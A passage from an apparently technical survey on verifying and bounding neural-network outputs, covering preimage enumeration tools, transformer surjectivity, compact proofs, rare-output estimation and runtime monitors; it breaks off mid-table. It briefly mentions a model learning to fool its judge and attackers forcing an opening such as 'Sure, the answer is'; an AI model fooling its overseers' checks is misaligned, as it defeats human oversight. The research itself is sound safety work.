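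The exact algorithm uses a conventional verifier to check whether any input in a region violates the property and whether any input satisfies it. If the region contains both kinds of input, the algorithm halves it and repeats the checks on each half. Otherwise the region is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and the algorithm adds its size to the total.

They proved that the counting problem is #P-complete ("sharp-P-complete"). An NP problem is to decide whether a solution exists, and the corresponding #P problem is to count the solutions. A #P-complete problem is in #P and is at least as hard as every other problem in #P. The proof reuses the translation of 3-SAT formulas into networks. Each choice of true and false that satisfies the formula corresponds to one violating input, so counting the violating inputs also counts the satisfying choices. This correspondence is exact if the network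 uses the corrected test for 0 and 1 given earlier.

Counting violations is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist, because a count above zero shows that one does. It can be much harder, as with a formula that is true if at least one of several groups of conditions holds, such as "a and b, or c and not d". Finding a solution to such a formula is trivial, since satisfying any one group is enough, but counting all the solutions is #P-complete because the groups overlap. A fast algorithm for every NP problem would make ordinary verification easy, but no one knows how to use one to count exactly and quickly. A count is also harder to check than a single violation, because there is no known short proof that exactly 8,951 inputs violate a property.

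Approximate counting is easier when violations are common. Fewer than 5,000 random runs are enough to estimate the example's 14 per cent violation rate to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence. Rare violations remain hard to count, because a method that always came within a factor of two of the true count would also solve the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any violations exist. Listing all the unsafe regions as non-overlapping boxes is #P-hard too, since adding up their sizes would give the exact count.

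### Polytopes inside and around the preimage

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) approximates the preimage with two unions of polytopes, one inside it and one containing it. The tool, also called PREMAP, computes the same kind of linear bounds as the leading verifiers, but keeps them as functions of the input instead of reducing them to a single number.

In the example, choosing the lower line h ≥ z for both units gives y ≥ z1 + z2 = 2x1. The true output therefore exceeds 1.5 wherever 2x1 does, so the strip x1 > 0.75 lies inside the preimage and covers 8/9 of it. The upper lines give y ≤ x1 + 2, so every unsafe input has x1 > −0.5. The outer polytope x1 > −0.5 contains the whole preimage but is 5.3 times as large.

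To bring the two closer together, PREMAP works as follows:

1. Compute linear bounds for the inequalities that define the output set.
2. Adjust the slopes of the lines to make the inner polytope as large as possible, or the outer one as small as possible.
3. Estimate from random samples which part of the domain has the largest gap between the polytope and the preimage.
4. Split that part, either on an input or on the sign of a unit, and repeat.

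In the example, splitting on the signs of z1 and z2 gives the trapezoid and the two triangles exactly. When U is the unsafe set, the outer polytopes are more useful for a safety argument, because every input outside them is proved safe. The inner polytopes contain only inputs that lead to an unsafe output.

Zhang and colleagues tested PREMAP on small controllers, looking for the inputs that lead to a chosen action. They stopped each run at a target coverage. The targets were 90 per cent for inner polytopes and 110 per cent for outer ones in the first two rows, and 75 and 125 per cent in the others.

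| Task | Varying inputs | Hidden units | Inner polytopes | Outer polytopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a parking space | 2 | 20 | 4 cover 95% in 1.1 s | 4 with 108% of the volume in 1.1 s |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3 | 21 | 15 cover 91% in 11 s | 1 with 104% in 1.0 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 128 | 66 cover 76% in 31 s | 22 with 125% in 11 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 8 | 128 | 97 cover 75% in 76 s | 90 with 125% in 72 s |
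| Rejoining a lead aircraft | 8 | 512 | 677 cover 75% in 590 s | 43 with 124% in 42 s |

An exact method took 53 minutes on average for the parking network and 106 minutes for the collision-avoidance networks, where it produced 131 polytopes.

The polytopes are proved correct, but the coverage figures are estimated from random samples. The volume of the true preimage is unknown, and computing the exact volume of even one polytope is #P-hard when the number of dimensions can vary. The same problem arises when PREMAP checks whether at least a given share of inputs leads to the right action. Zhang and colleagues proved this check sound assuming exact volumes, but their printed algorithm calls a routine that estimates them. If that routine uses samples, the answer holds only with some level of confidence.

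In one test of PREMAP on handwritten digits, each of the 784 pixels could vary by up to 0.04 from its value in a chosen image. α,β-CROWN could not determine whether the network always gave the right answer within this range. In three seconds, PREMAP found two polytopes in which the answer is always right, and it estimated from samples that they covered 100 per cent of the range. This does not prove robustness, because the samples could have missed a small uncovered region where the network gives a wrong answer.

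Larger changes to an image made the preimage harder to cover. When every pixel could vary by 0.09, PREMAP needed 563 polytopes and six minutes to cover 75 per cent of the preimage. When a patch of 8 by 7 pixels in the corner could take any values, 954 polytopes covered only 21 per cent.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska, 2025) improves PREMAP for such patches, which might represent graffiti or a sunbeam on a traffic sign. After each split, the improved version also tightens the bounds in earlier layers. It draws new samples as the parts shrink and chooses the next unit to split based on how much looseness each unit contributes.

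The tests used colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with patches of 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels, so 27 to 108 of the 3,072 inputs could vary. For a convolutional network that reads traffic signs, the new version reached 90 per cent coverage within ten minutes in 358 of 500 cases, compared with 244 for the old one. Excluding cases that needed no splitting, the figures were 185 and 54 out of 342. Splitting on units, as both versions did in these tests, suits images better than controllers. On the aircraft-rejoining task, the new version covered only 21 per cent with 4,743 parts.

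### Accepting regions on statistical evidence

ε-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues developed to enumerate safe regions, replaces the linear bounds with random runs of the network:

1. Take a region and run the network on n random inputs from it.
2. If every output is safe, accept the region as safe. If every output is unsafe, record it as unsafe.
3. If the outputs are mixed, halve the region and repeat for each half.
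4. Stop splitting when the sides of a region reach a minimum length ε, and leave that region undecided.

Step 2 can prove that a region is mixed, by finding one safe and one unsafe output, but it cannot prove that a region is safe. If all n sampled outputs are safe, the tolerance-limit formula gives a minimum share R of the region's volume that is safe, with a stated confidence. In the tests, n was 3,500, R was 99.5 per cent and the overall confidence was 99.9 per cent, so the guarantee allows up to 0.5 per cent of each accepted region to be unsafe.

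The altered example network from the previous section falls within this allowance. If outputs above 2 are unsafe, there is a 96 per cent chance that all 3,500 samples miss the network's small unsafe triangle, in which case ε-ProVe accepts the whole square as safe.

The published formula for n, the number of samples per region, needs a small correction. It counts only the regions the method finally accepts or rejects, but it should count every test, because each test of a region is another chance to accept a bad one. With 3,500 samples per region, the total risk of accepting a bad region stays below one in a thousand for up to about 41,000 tests.

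ε-ProVe also comes with a guarantee about how much of the safe set it finds. If boxes with sides of at least kε can make up the safe set, the method finds at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of it, where d is the number of inputs. This guarantee does not apply to the larger networks in the tests. It requires ε^d to be greater than 1 − R, which was 0.005. With inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1 and k at least 3, ε can be at most 1/3, so for five inputs ε^d is at most 0.0041.

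In tests, the regions ε-ProVe found still covered nearly as much of the domain as was safe. For a network with two inputs, it returned 335 regions covering 78.5 per cent of the domain in 0.4 seconds, while an exact count took 234 minutes and found that 79.1 per cent was safe. For a robot-navigation network with 22 inputs, it took a minute to find 545 regions covering 64.7 per cent of the domain, of which an estimated 67.6 per cent was safe, based on sampling. On property φ2 of one ACAS Xu network, 2,462 regions covered 97.5 per cent of the domain, of which an estimated 99.25 per cent was safe.

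### Fewer and larger regions

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) presents RF-ProVe, a method meant to produce shorter lists. RF-ProVe runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains many shallow decision trees to predict which inputs lead to the chosen output. Each branch of a tree ends in a box of inputs. RF-ProVe keeps the boxes in which every sampled input leads to that output, then tests them on fresh samples and discards any that fail.

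The table compares the three methods on the same computer. Each entry gives the number of regions, the estimated share of the preimage they cover and the running time.

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical collision avoidance | 15, 90.8%, 13 s | 122, 90.5%, 0.7 s | 15, 90.5%, 0.3 s |
| Balancing a pole | 66, 75.5%, 32 s | 72, 76.5%, 2 s | 22, 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 97, 75.1%, 85 s | 440, 76.5%, 12 s | 42, 75.6%, 59 s |
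| Rejoining a lead aircraft | 1,002, 78.7%, 656 s | 4,929, 85.0%, 260 s | 136, 90.1%, 66 s |

PREMAP's regions contain no wrong inputs. In the other two columns, up to 0.5 per cent of the volume was wrong. Without the fresh samples, RF-ProVe's error on the aircraft-rejoining task rose from 0.3 to 3.4 per cent.

The guarantee for RF-ProVe has two weaknesses. The algorithm skips the fresh test for any box that already contains enough training samples, but those samples helped shape the box, so they aren't an independent test of it. The boxes can also overlap in their correct parts but not in their errors, in which case their combined error can exceed the limit for each box.

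Another approach is to build a predictor whose preimages are simple by design. In *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, Hess and Feuerriegel (2026) define the prediction as the minimum of several functions, each of which increases with distance from its own centre. The inputs where the prediction is at most a threshold g then form a union of ellipsoids, at most one per function. Hess and Feuerriegel proved that such predictors can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain as closely as desired, but the theorem does not limit how many ellipsoids this takes. The preimage is exact only for the new predictor, so the method does not help with a network already in service.

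### Using unsafe regions in training

A list of probable violations can be useful even without a proof. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses such a list to train networks that certify controllers. Each certificate is a function V of the system's state. Every state with V ≤ 0 must meet the safety limits, and the controller must take the system from it to another state with V ≤ 0. The states that break either rule form a preimage, which must be empty.

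An earlier method searched for violations one at a time by following gradients. Clement and colleagues used decision trees, as in RF-ProVe, to find boxes of likely violations. They drew states from the boxes, checked each one and retrained V on the real violations. When they found no more, an exact solver checked the entire domain, so a violation that the trees missed could lengthen the process but could not produce a false certificate.

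For a robot arm with six state variables, using boxes increased the certified region from 49 to 70 per cent of the states that were safe in simulation and cut the average total time from 7,955 to 1,732 seconds. With uniform random samples instead of boxes, training did not produce a verified certificate for the arm within 5,000 steps. For a pole balanced on a cart, boxes cut the time from 8,326 to 1,970 seconds, but the certified region did not grow. Clement and colleagues say this is because boxes fit the curved boundary of the unsafe set poorly.

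The researchers also used a certificate to override unsafe steering in a model racing car. In five simulated runs, the car hit an obstacle every time without the override and never with it. The proof covers a neural network's approximation of the car's motion, so it applies to the car only if that approximation is accurate enough.

### What a person can learn from a list of regions

For the aircraft-rejoining task, ε-ProVe returned 4,929 boxes. Each eight-dimensional box takes 16 numbers to describe, so the list contains about 79,000 numbers, more than the network's roughly 70,000 parameters. Someone who cannot understand the network from its weights is unlikely to understand it from this list. A computer can still use the list to check whether an input lies in one of the boxes, or to estimate how often failures will occur under a new pattern of use without running the network again.

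A list can be long largely because of the shape of the regions. In the example, the single box x1 > 0.75 covers 8/9 of the unsafe inputs. The rest lie in two small triangles, whose sloping sides boxes can only approximate in steps. Three boxes cover 94 per cent of the preimage, but covering 99.9 per cent by repeated halving takes 255, even though a trapezoid and two triangles describe the preimage exactly. The 512 intervals of the repeated function t are easy to describe as evenly spaced stripes, but the pattern is hard to see in a list of their endpoints. Marzari and colleagues argue that compact regions are easier to interpret, and they measure compactness by the number of regions, which is only a rough guide to whether a person will understand them.

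A more useful summary of the example would be this:

| x1 | Share of the domain | Unsafe inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 75% | None |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 12.5% | One in eight, all with x2 above 0.75 or below −0.75 |
| Above 0.75 | 12.5% | All |

It separates the inputs that are always safe from those that are always unsafe, and confines the complicated boundary to one row. An engineer could simplify it further by forbidding every input with x1 above 0.5, which excludes some safe inputs but doesn't depend on the boundary's exact shape. The same simplification works in higher dimensions if a few large boxes contain all of PREMAP's outer polytopes, because everything outside the boxes is then proved safe. Regions from ε-ProVe don't provide this proof, because those it accepts as safe may contain unsafe inputs.

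The summary would also have to cover how often the inputs occur and how bad the outputs are. The example is unsafe on 14 per cent of the square, but it never fails if x1 never exceeds 0.5 in service. An output of 1.51 may matter much less than an output of 2. Each entry should be marked as proved, estimated from samples or undecided.

Such a table only makes sense if the inputs mean something to the reader, as distance and speed do, so it does not suit images with thousands of separate pixels. For images, Björklund and colleagues drew maps. They placed a patch of 4 by 4 pixels at each position on a grid over a picture of the digit 5, and coloured the position by the estimated share of patch contents that left the network's answer unchanged. Other maps showed how many splits each position needed and how much of the preimage the polytopes covered. Coverage stayed low around the places where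 two patches could turn the 5 into an 8. The maps are quick to read, but they reduce a set in 48 dimensions to one number for each position, so they do not show which patch contents change the answer.

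## Networks too large or opaque for exact analysis

Nearly all the whole-domain results so far concern networks with a few measured inputs, such as distances, speeds or electrical loads. Networks that read camera images or write text are much larger, but size is only one of three obstacles to bounding their outputs:

- Size: the network has too many units for a verifier to split on.
- Domain: nobody can describe the permitted inputs in a form that a verifier can use.
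- Specification: nobody can state formally which outputs are unsafe.

A faster verifier helps only with size.

### Vision networks and language models

For a network that steers a car by camera, the input domain is the biggest problem, as the attempts to model a camera's images showed. The specification is a smaller problem. A limit on the steering angle is easy to state, though a condition such as "when the road bends to the right" is not. Size is also a problem. The largest networks in the verification competitions have 138 million parameters, and each verification question about them covers only changes to a single photograph.

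By contrast, a language model that answers the public has an easily defined input domain but no formal specification. Users can type anything, so the domain is every sequence of tokens up to some maximum length, a finite set but one far too large to enumerate. No formula separates harmful text from harmless text, and the same chemical recipe can be either, depending on who asks and why. Size is also a greater problem than the parameter count suggests, because a transformer, the usual design for language models, applies its units again at every token. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a verifier must bound 1,000 copies of each unit.

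Researchers can replace the missing specification with a formal substitute. For "writes buggy code", *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) suggests asking a second language model whether the code contains bugs and checking whether its answer ends in "yes". This definition is exact, but a proof would have to cover both models and would inherit the second model's mistakes. *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, adds that a model more capable than its judge could learn to fool the judge.

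### Networks that can produce every output

Even with unlimited computing power, an analyst might find that a large network's image, the set of all outputs it can produce, is too big to fit inside any useful safe set. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that many modern designs are *surjective*, meaning that their image is the entire output space, if the inputs can be any vectors (lists of real numbers).

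The main result concerns a building block called Pre-LayerNorm, which appears throughout modern transformers. The block rescales its input vector x to a standard size, computes something from the rescaled version, and adds the result to the original:

g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

LN is layer normalisation, the rescaling step, and f can be any continuous function. The length of LN(x) is bounded however long x is, and because f is continuous, the length of f(LN(x)) is bounded too. If M is the greatest length of f(LN(x)), the block moves every vector by at most M.

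When x is a single number, this is enough to show that g reaches every target y. At x = y − M the output is at most y, and at x = y + M it is at least y, so somewhere in between it equals y. For longer vectors, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous function from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was:

1. Choose any target output y.
2. Define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)).
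3. F(x) is never longer than ‖y‖ + M, where ‖y‖ is the length of y, so F maps the ball of that radius into itself.
4. By Brouwer's theorem, some x* satisfies F(x*) = x*.
5. Then x* + f(LN(x*)) = y, so x* is an input that produces y.

The published proof leaves out the small constant that software adds inside the normalisation to avoid dividing by zero. The theorem is false without this constant, although Jiang and Haghtalab treat the omission as harmless. Normalisation would change abruptly near vectors whose entries are all equal. If f returned its input, the block would push every other vector away from these equal-entry vectors by √d, where d is the number of entries, and no input would produce the outputs in the resulting gap. Real networks include the constant, so the theorem applies to them.

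Other building blocks vary. In the table, "almost all weights" means that the exceptions have zero volume, as a line does within a square.

| Building block | Can it produce every output? |
|---|---|
| Any continuous layer with Pre-LayerNorm | Yes, for all weights |
| Retention, a simplified form of attention | Yes, for almost all weights and almost all outputs |
| Standard attention on its own | No, for a set of weights with positive volume |
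| Two-layer ReLU or GELU network on its own | No, for a set of weights with positive volume |
| Blocks that normalise after adding | No, because normalisation fixes the size of the output |

*Attention* is the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, and GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The running example shows why a plain ReLU network can fail. Both of its output weights are positive, so y can't be negative for any input, even if the weights change slightly.

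The proof for retention works through the sequence one vector at a time. Each step requires solving Mx + (xᵀNx)x = y, where M and N are matrices. The left side changes sign when x does, so for y = 0 the non-zero solutions come in pairs, and x = 0 makes the total odd. For almost all weights, the left side grows without limit as x grows, so no solution can go to infinity as y moves away from zero. Solutions can then appear or vanish only in pairs, so at least one always remains.

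The result extends to whole networks by composition. For any chosen output, some input to the last block produces it, some input to the block before produces that input, and so on back to the start. A GPT-type transformer consists entirely of Pre-LayerNorm blocks, so the vector leaving its last block can take any value. Jiang and Haghtalab apply the same reasoning to image generators that turn random noise into a picture by fixed steps, and to a transformer that controls a walking robot.

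### Restricting the inputs or the outputs

If X contains every vector, the safety claim f(X) ⊆ S fails for every S smaller than the whole output space. Safety training can't change this, because the theorem holds for all weights. Bounding the output requires either restricting the inputs or adding a step after the network that restricts the outputs.

For restricted inputs, the same reasoning gives both an inner and an outer bound. Jiang and Haghtalab show that a whole stack of blocks moves a vector by at most some fixed distance C. Consider all inputs of length at most r. No output can be longer than r + C, and by Brouwer's theorem every vector of length at most r − C is an output:

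ball of radius r − C ⊆ f(ball of radius r) ⊆ ball of radius r + C

If r is less than C, the inner ball is empty, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the network can produce any particular output. The outer ball is a valid bound for any r, but it is probably loose in a network with many blocks.

### What changes with tokens

A language model's users choose tokens, and the model converts each token into one vector from a fixed list. If prompts have a maximum length, the input domain is finite, so the last block can produce only finitely many vectors.

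Language models write one token at a time and take what they have written as further input. Jiang and Haghtalab proved that if a model feeds its output vector straight back in, some pairs of successive outputs are impossible, because the second is always within a fixed distance C of the first. A real language model converts the vector into a token before feeding it back, so the proof doesn't directly apply to it.

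For a model that outputs tokens, the number of possible prompts limits how many different texts it can produce. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and always picks the token with the highest score, so each prompt leads to exactly one text. There are about 100,000 times as many texts of 1,001 tokens as there are prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, so the model can produce at most about one in 100,000 of those texts. We can't tell from this limit which texts the model can produce, and they could include every harmful one.

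Models in everyday use usually pick tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. Every token then has some probability of following every prompt. Because every text is possible, the set of possible outputs contains no information, and only the probabilities matter.

### How much practical risk the theorem shows

Jiang and Haghtalab tested their result on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by using gradient descent to find one input vector at a time. They found inputs that made GPT-2 produce all 45 target texts. Twenty were sentences from 2025 newspaper articles, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training, and 25 were strings of random words. The search took about ten seconds per token. They conclude that if a model can reproduce a copyrighted sentence, this is weak evidence that it trained on the sentence, at least when the input is far from ordinary use.

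The theorem shouldn't be read as a measure of danger, because a function can be surjective and still harmless, as the identity function is. An attacker also needs to set the input vectors directly, which a user typing prompts can't do, and the theorem doesn't give a practical way to find the right input. For text, the attacker must also know the target in advance, and someone who already has the harmful text gains little by making a model repeat it.

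Jiang and Haghtalab accept these limits but think that some risk remains. An attacker may need to force only an opening such as "Sure, the answer is", after which the model supplies information the attacker did not have. They see more danger in robotics, where the attacker may know exactly which movement would cause harm, but the theorem assumes that observation vectors can have arbitrarily large values, whereas a camera's pixel values have fixed limits. They take the theorem as further evidence that safety training is not enough without output filters. But its result is the same for a carefully trained network and one with random weights, so it cannot show which is safer in use.

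### Shorter proofs from understanding

When the inputs are restricted, network size becomes a problem again. A general-purpose verifier treats a network as an arbitrary arrangement of units, but someone who knows why the network works may be able to prove the same property in far fewer steps. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on transformers with a single attention layer, trained to find the largest of K numbers. They compared each proof's length, measured by the computation needed to check it, with the accuracy it guaranteed.

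An idealised model that finds the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 shows the trade-off. It gives each number k attention in proportion to e^k, adds up the attention for repeated numbers, and outputs the number with the highest total. It makes a mistake only when the largest number appears once and the number one below it appears three times, because the three copies together get 3/e, or about 1.1, times as much attention as the largest number. That happens for 252 of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

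| Proof | Checks | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 16,777,216 | 99.998% |
| For each pair of numbers, check whether three copies of the smaller could beat the larger | 2,016 | 93.9% |
| Do the same for one, two and three copies | 6,048 | 99.998% |

The second proof is short, but its bound is loose because it establishes nothing about inputs that contain both the largest number and the number just below it. The third uses a better account of how the model fails. Its bound is as tight as the one from trying every input, and it takes less than a thousandth as many checks.

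A trained model is harder to analyze because its attention follows no exact formula. If the small deviations from a formula have no pattern, checking them individually makes the proof long, while assuming the worst about all of them makes the bound loose. The worst cases also accumulate across the steps of the computation. Gross and colleagues call these deviations structureless errors and consider them a key obstacle.

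They found preliminary evidence that understanding a model shortens proofs about it, and that the tightness of a bound can show how faithful an explanation is. They could do little to shorten the part of the proof about what attention copies to the output. Their models also lacked the normalisation and the layers of ReLU or similar units that ordinary language models have.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method and cites follow-up studies from 2024 and 2025. A program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. A wrong explanation makes the bound looser or the computation longer but cannot make the bound false, so nobody has to trust the explanation or the person or AI system that produced it.

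Full explanations are still rare even for tiny networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, intended as hard test cases. One task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. *AlgZoo* discusses three networks in detail and fully explains the smallest but not the largest.

### Estimating the probability of very rare outputs

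Where a proof is infeasible, an analyst can try to estimate how often a dangerous output occurs. Wu and Hilton define the problem as estimating the probability that a model produces an exactly defined kind of output on a given distribution of inputs, when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling. Rare outputs matter because a widely used model may run far more often in service than in training, and because an attacker can search for the inputs that cause them.

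Their test used three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, in which each token was independent of the others. Each method had to estimate the probability that a particular token would receive the highest score. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured with 4.3 billion runs. Each method could use as much computation as 65,536 runs. With that many random samples, an event with a probability of one in a billion has about a one in 15,000 chance of appearing.

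They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling, introduced earlier, here concentrates on inputs that produce the target token. One version adjusts each token separately, and another takes a random walk through whole inputs.
- Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values and calculates how often they would produce the target. The better version splits the final internal vector into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. By pairing every first part with every second part, it turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

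Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by the pairing method. A simpler extrapolation that assumed a Gaussian distribution did barely better than guessing a constant. But importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability.

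The scoring penalty was infinite for an estimate of exactly zero, and many estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They use a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

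The choice of penalty affects which method performs best. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, Wu and Hilton's penalty is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets only 1.4. The pairing method tends to overestimate, so it does well under penalties like this.

Parulekar and Liu also introduced a new estimator that reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of internal vectors, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes altered copies of them and repeats. Nine stages that each keep a tenth of the population correspond to a probability of one in a billion. When under- and overestimates counted about equally, this estimator beat the pairing method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the third model. When underestimates counted much more, the pairing method could do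 better. The new estimator draws its altered copies from a fitted distribution, so its accuracy depends on the quality of the fit.

### Estimates without samples

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set a more specific goal of doing at least as well as random sampling by analysing the weights. *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain with a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10^-18. Measuring that directly would take about 10^18 samples, but about three million are enough for a rough estimate of the three separate probabilities. If the conditions always occur together, however, the probability of catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times higher.

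Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved the goal for one kind of network. MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are plain layered networks like the running example. Suppose the example's two inputs are independent standard Gaussians. Then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are also Gaussian, each with variance 2, and the average of the ReLU of each is 1/√π. We can therefore calculate the average output, 2/√π or about 1.13, without running the network.

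After the first layer, the values are no longer Gaussian. The method describes them by their *cumulants*, which are the means, variances, covariances, and higher-order terms that measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. It calculates each layer's cumulants up to a chosen order from those of the layer before, and drops the higher-order ones.

Wu and colleagues tested this on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer and random weights. With two hidden layers, the average squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than with sampling for the same amount of computation, and with four it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

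They also estimated how often a value in a four-layer network would exceed a high threshold. Their estimates used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, and the typical error was below 30 per cent for probabilities of around two in a million. That many random samples would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

### Why these estimates are semiformal

Wu and colleagues proved a theorem about their method's accuracy, but it covers only the average error over random weights in networks with polynomial units. For any particular network, the estimate depends on the assumption that the ignored cumulants are small. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, calls such a step heuristic, meaning it is a numerical approximation that may lack a rigorous justification. The analysis is semiformal because it combines exact calculations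 from the weights with such unproved assumptions.

The running example shows how far wrong an estimate can be. With Gaussian inputs, y has a mean of 1.13 and a variance of 1.36. A Gaussian approximation with that mean and variance makes y negative 17 per cent of the time, although y is never negative. It also gives a probability of about one in 66,000 that y exceeds 6, when the true figure is about one in 740. Tracking more cumulants usually reduces such errors in wide networks, but the result is still not an outer bound, and it can be too low for the rare events that matter most.

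Trained networks are the main open problem, because training creates structure that random weights lack. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to record this structure as it forms and pass it to the estimator. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. ARC has had more success getting others to work on random networks, and it has teamed up with the company AIcrowd on a public contest to improve its estimates for them.

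In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes that nobody can analyse how GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model, works and predict from that how often it will solve problems of a given type, and that the only way to find out is to run it. He thinks explanations for such behaviour very probably exist, but sees a less than 50 per cent chance that finding them is practical. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems surpass its researchers.

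### AI-written proofs

AI systems might also produce the missing proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to bring the formal verification of ordinary software into the mainstream. A language model's unreliability matters little here because a small program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones, and the model then has to try again.

AI systems could help verify larger networks by finding the explanation that a compact proof needs, or by helping to build better verifiers, as an AI programming tool did for Vibecheck's developers. But proofs about ordinary software are easier to write, because a programmer usually has a reason for believing, for example, that a loop stops before the end of a list, and the proof can follow that reason. Training a network doesn't produce such reasons. The hardness results also suggest that some true statements about networks have no short proof,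 in which case no AI system could find one.

AI-written proofs help much less with specifying the input domain. A proof about ordinary software might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, and the computer can enforce that size limit. A proof about a network that processes images from a car's camera would need an equally exact description of those images, and a proof checker cannot verify that the description matches what the camera records on the road.

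Specifying what to verify is also still a problem, because nobody has a definition of harmful text that applies as uniformly as "no memory errors" does to programs. An AI system could draft one, but a person would still have to judge whether it captured what people care about.

Some tasks allow a bound on the outputs without any analysis of the network. Kleppmann would like AI systems to prove that the code they write is correct. If a system releases a program only when a proof checker accepts its proof, then every program it releases has the proved property, whatever the network's size, weights or prompt, because the check restricts the outputs directly. Someone still has to choose the right property, since a program proved never to crash could still delete the user's files.

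## From a bound on the network to a safety argument

A program that checks every output before releasing it can protect a machine even if nobody can analyse the network, but an output that passes can still be wrong for the situation. A proof about the network itself has other weaknesses, because the installed program may compute a slightly different function than the one analysed, and a controller's outputs change the inputs it receives next.

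### Forcing the output into the safe set

*Clipping* replaces any output below a lower limit a, or above an upper limit b, with that limit:

clip(y) = min(max(y, a), b)

Clipping the example network's output at 1.5 shrinks its image from [0, 2] to [0, 1.5]. A one-line proof shows that clipping any network's output at a threshold keeps it at or below that threshold.

Clipping each output separately is not enough when a limit applies to several outputs together. Suppose a network sets the power of two motors that may each draw up to 60 kilowatts from a battery that can supply 100. A *projection layer* replaces the network's output with the nearest point in the safe set S, so a request for (60, 60) becomes (50, 50). Projection works only for quantities the network sets directly, so it cannot limit the line currents in a power grid.

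Engineers can also build the limits into the network's design. *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) proposes such a design. Engineers can describe the behaviour of a fuzzy self-organising map in meaningful expressions, and the network must obey constraints from a hazard analysis. For example, if the network's output is a weighted average of its rules' outputs, a limit that holds for every rule's output also holds for the network's output.

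A more flexible safeguard is an independent monitor, a simpler program that checks each proposed action and substitutes a safe one when necessary. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a demonstration by the aerospace company Collins and its partners. A neural network plans how one aircraft should avoid another, and a separate backup planner makes a second plan. The monitor predicts the paths of both aircraft, assesses the plans and selects one. The team tested the system with a moving weather cell and with a deliberately defective network.

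With such a monitor, the safety argument depends mainly on the monitor and the backup, which are much easier to analyse than the network. Newcomb and Ochoa report in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, a 2026 review of 46 studies, that Cofer's team generated the switching code for such a system from a formal specification, with a proof at each step.

A backup is valuable because analysis finds faults. Cofer and colleagues used the verifier Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The network always turned away from an aircraft flying in the same direction within 2,750 metres, but it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

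### Outputs that are within limits but wrong

A steering angle can be within its limits and still be wrong, for example by pointing left on a right-hand bend. The same problem arises with braking in the running example of *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024), where a network chooses the acceleration of a car approaching another that drives at a constant speed. Suppose the acceleration must lie between −5 and 2 metres per second squared, and the network makes one decision a second.

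At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres of full braking to match the other car's speed. If the gap is 50 metres and the network outputs 0, the gap shrinks to 30 metres after one second. Even with full braking from then on, the car hits the other car at a relative speed of 10 metres per second.

Let p be the gap, v the closing speed and a the acceleration. If the car is still closing in after a second, the choice leaves enough room when

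p − v − a/2 ≥ (v + a)²/10

The left side is the gap after one second, and the right side is the distance that full braking would then need. At 20 metres per second, the condition gives these limits:

| Gap (metres) | Accelerations that leave enough room |
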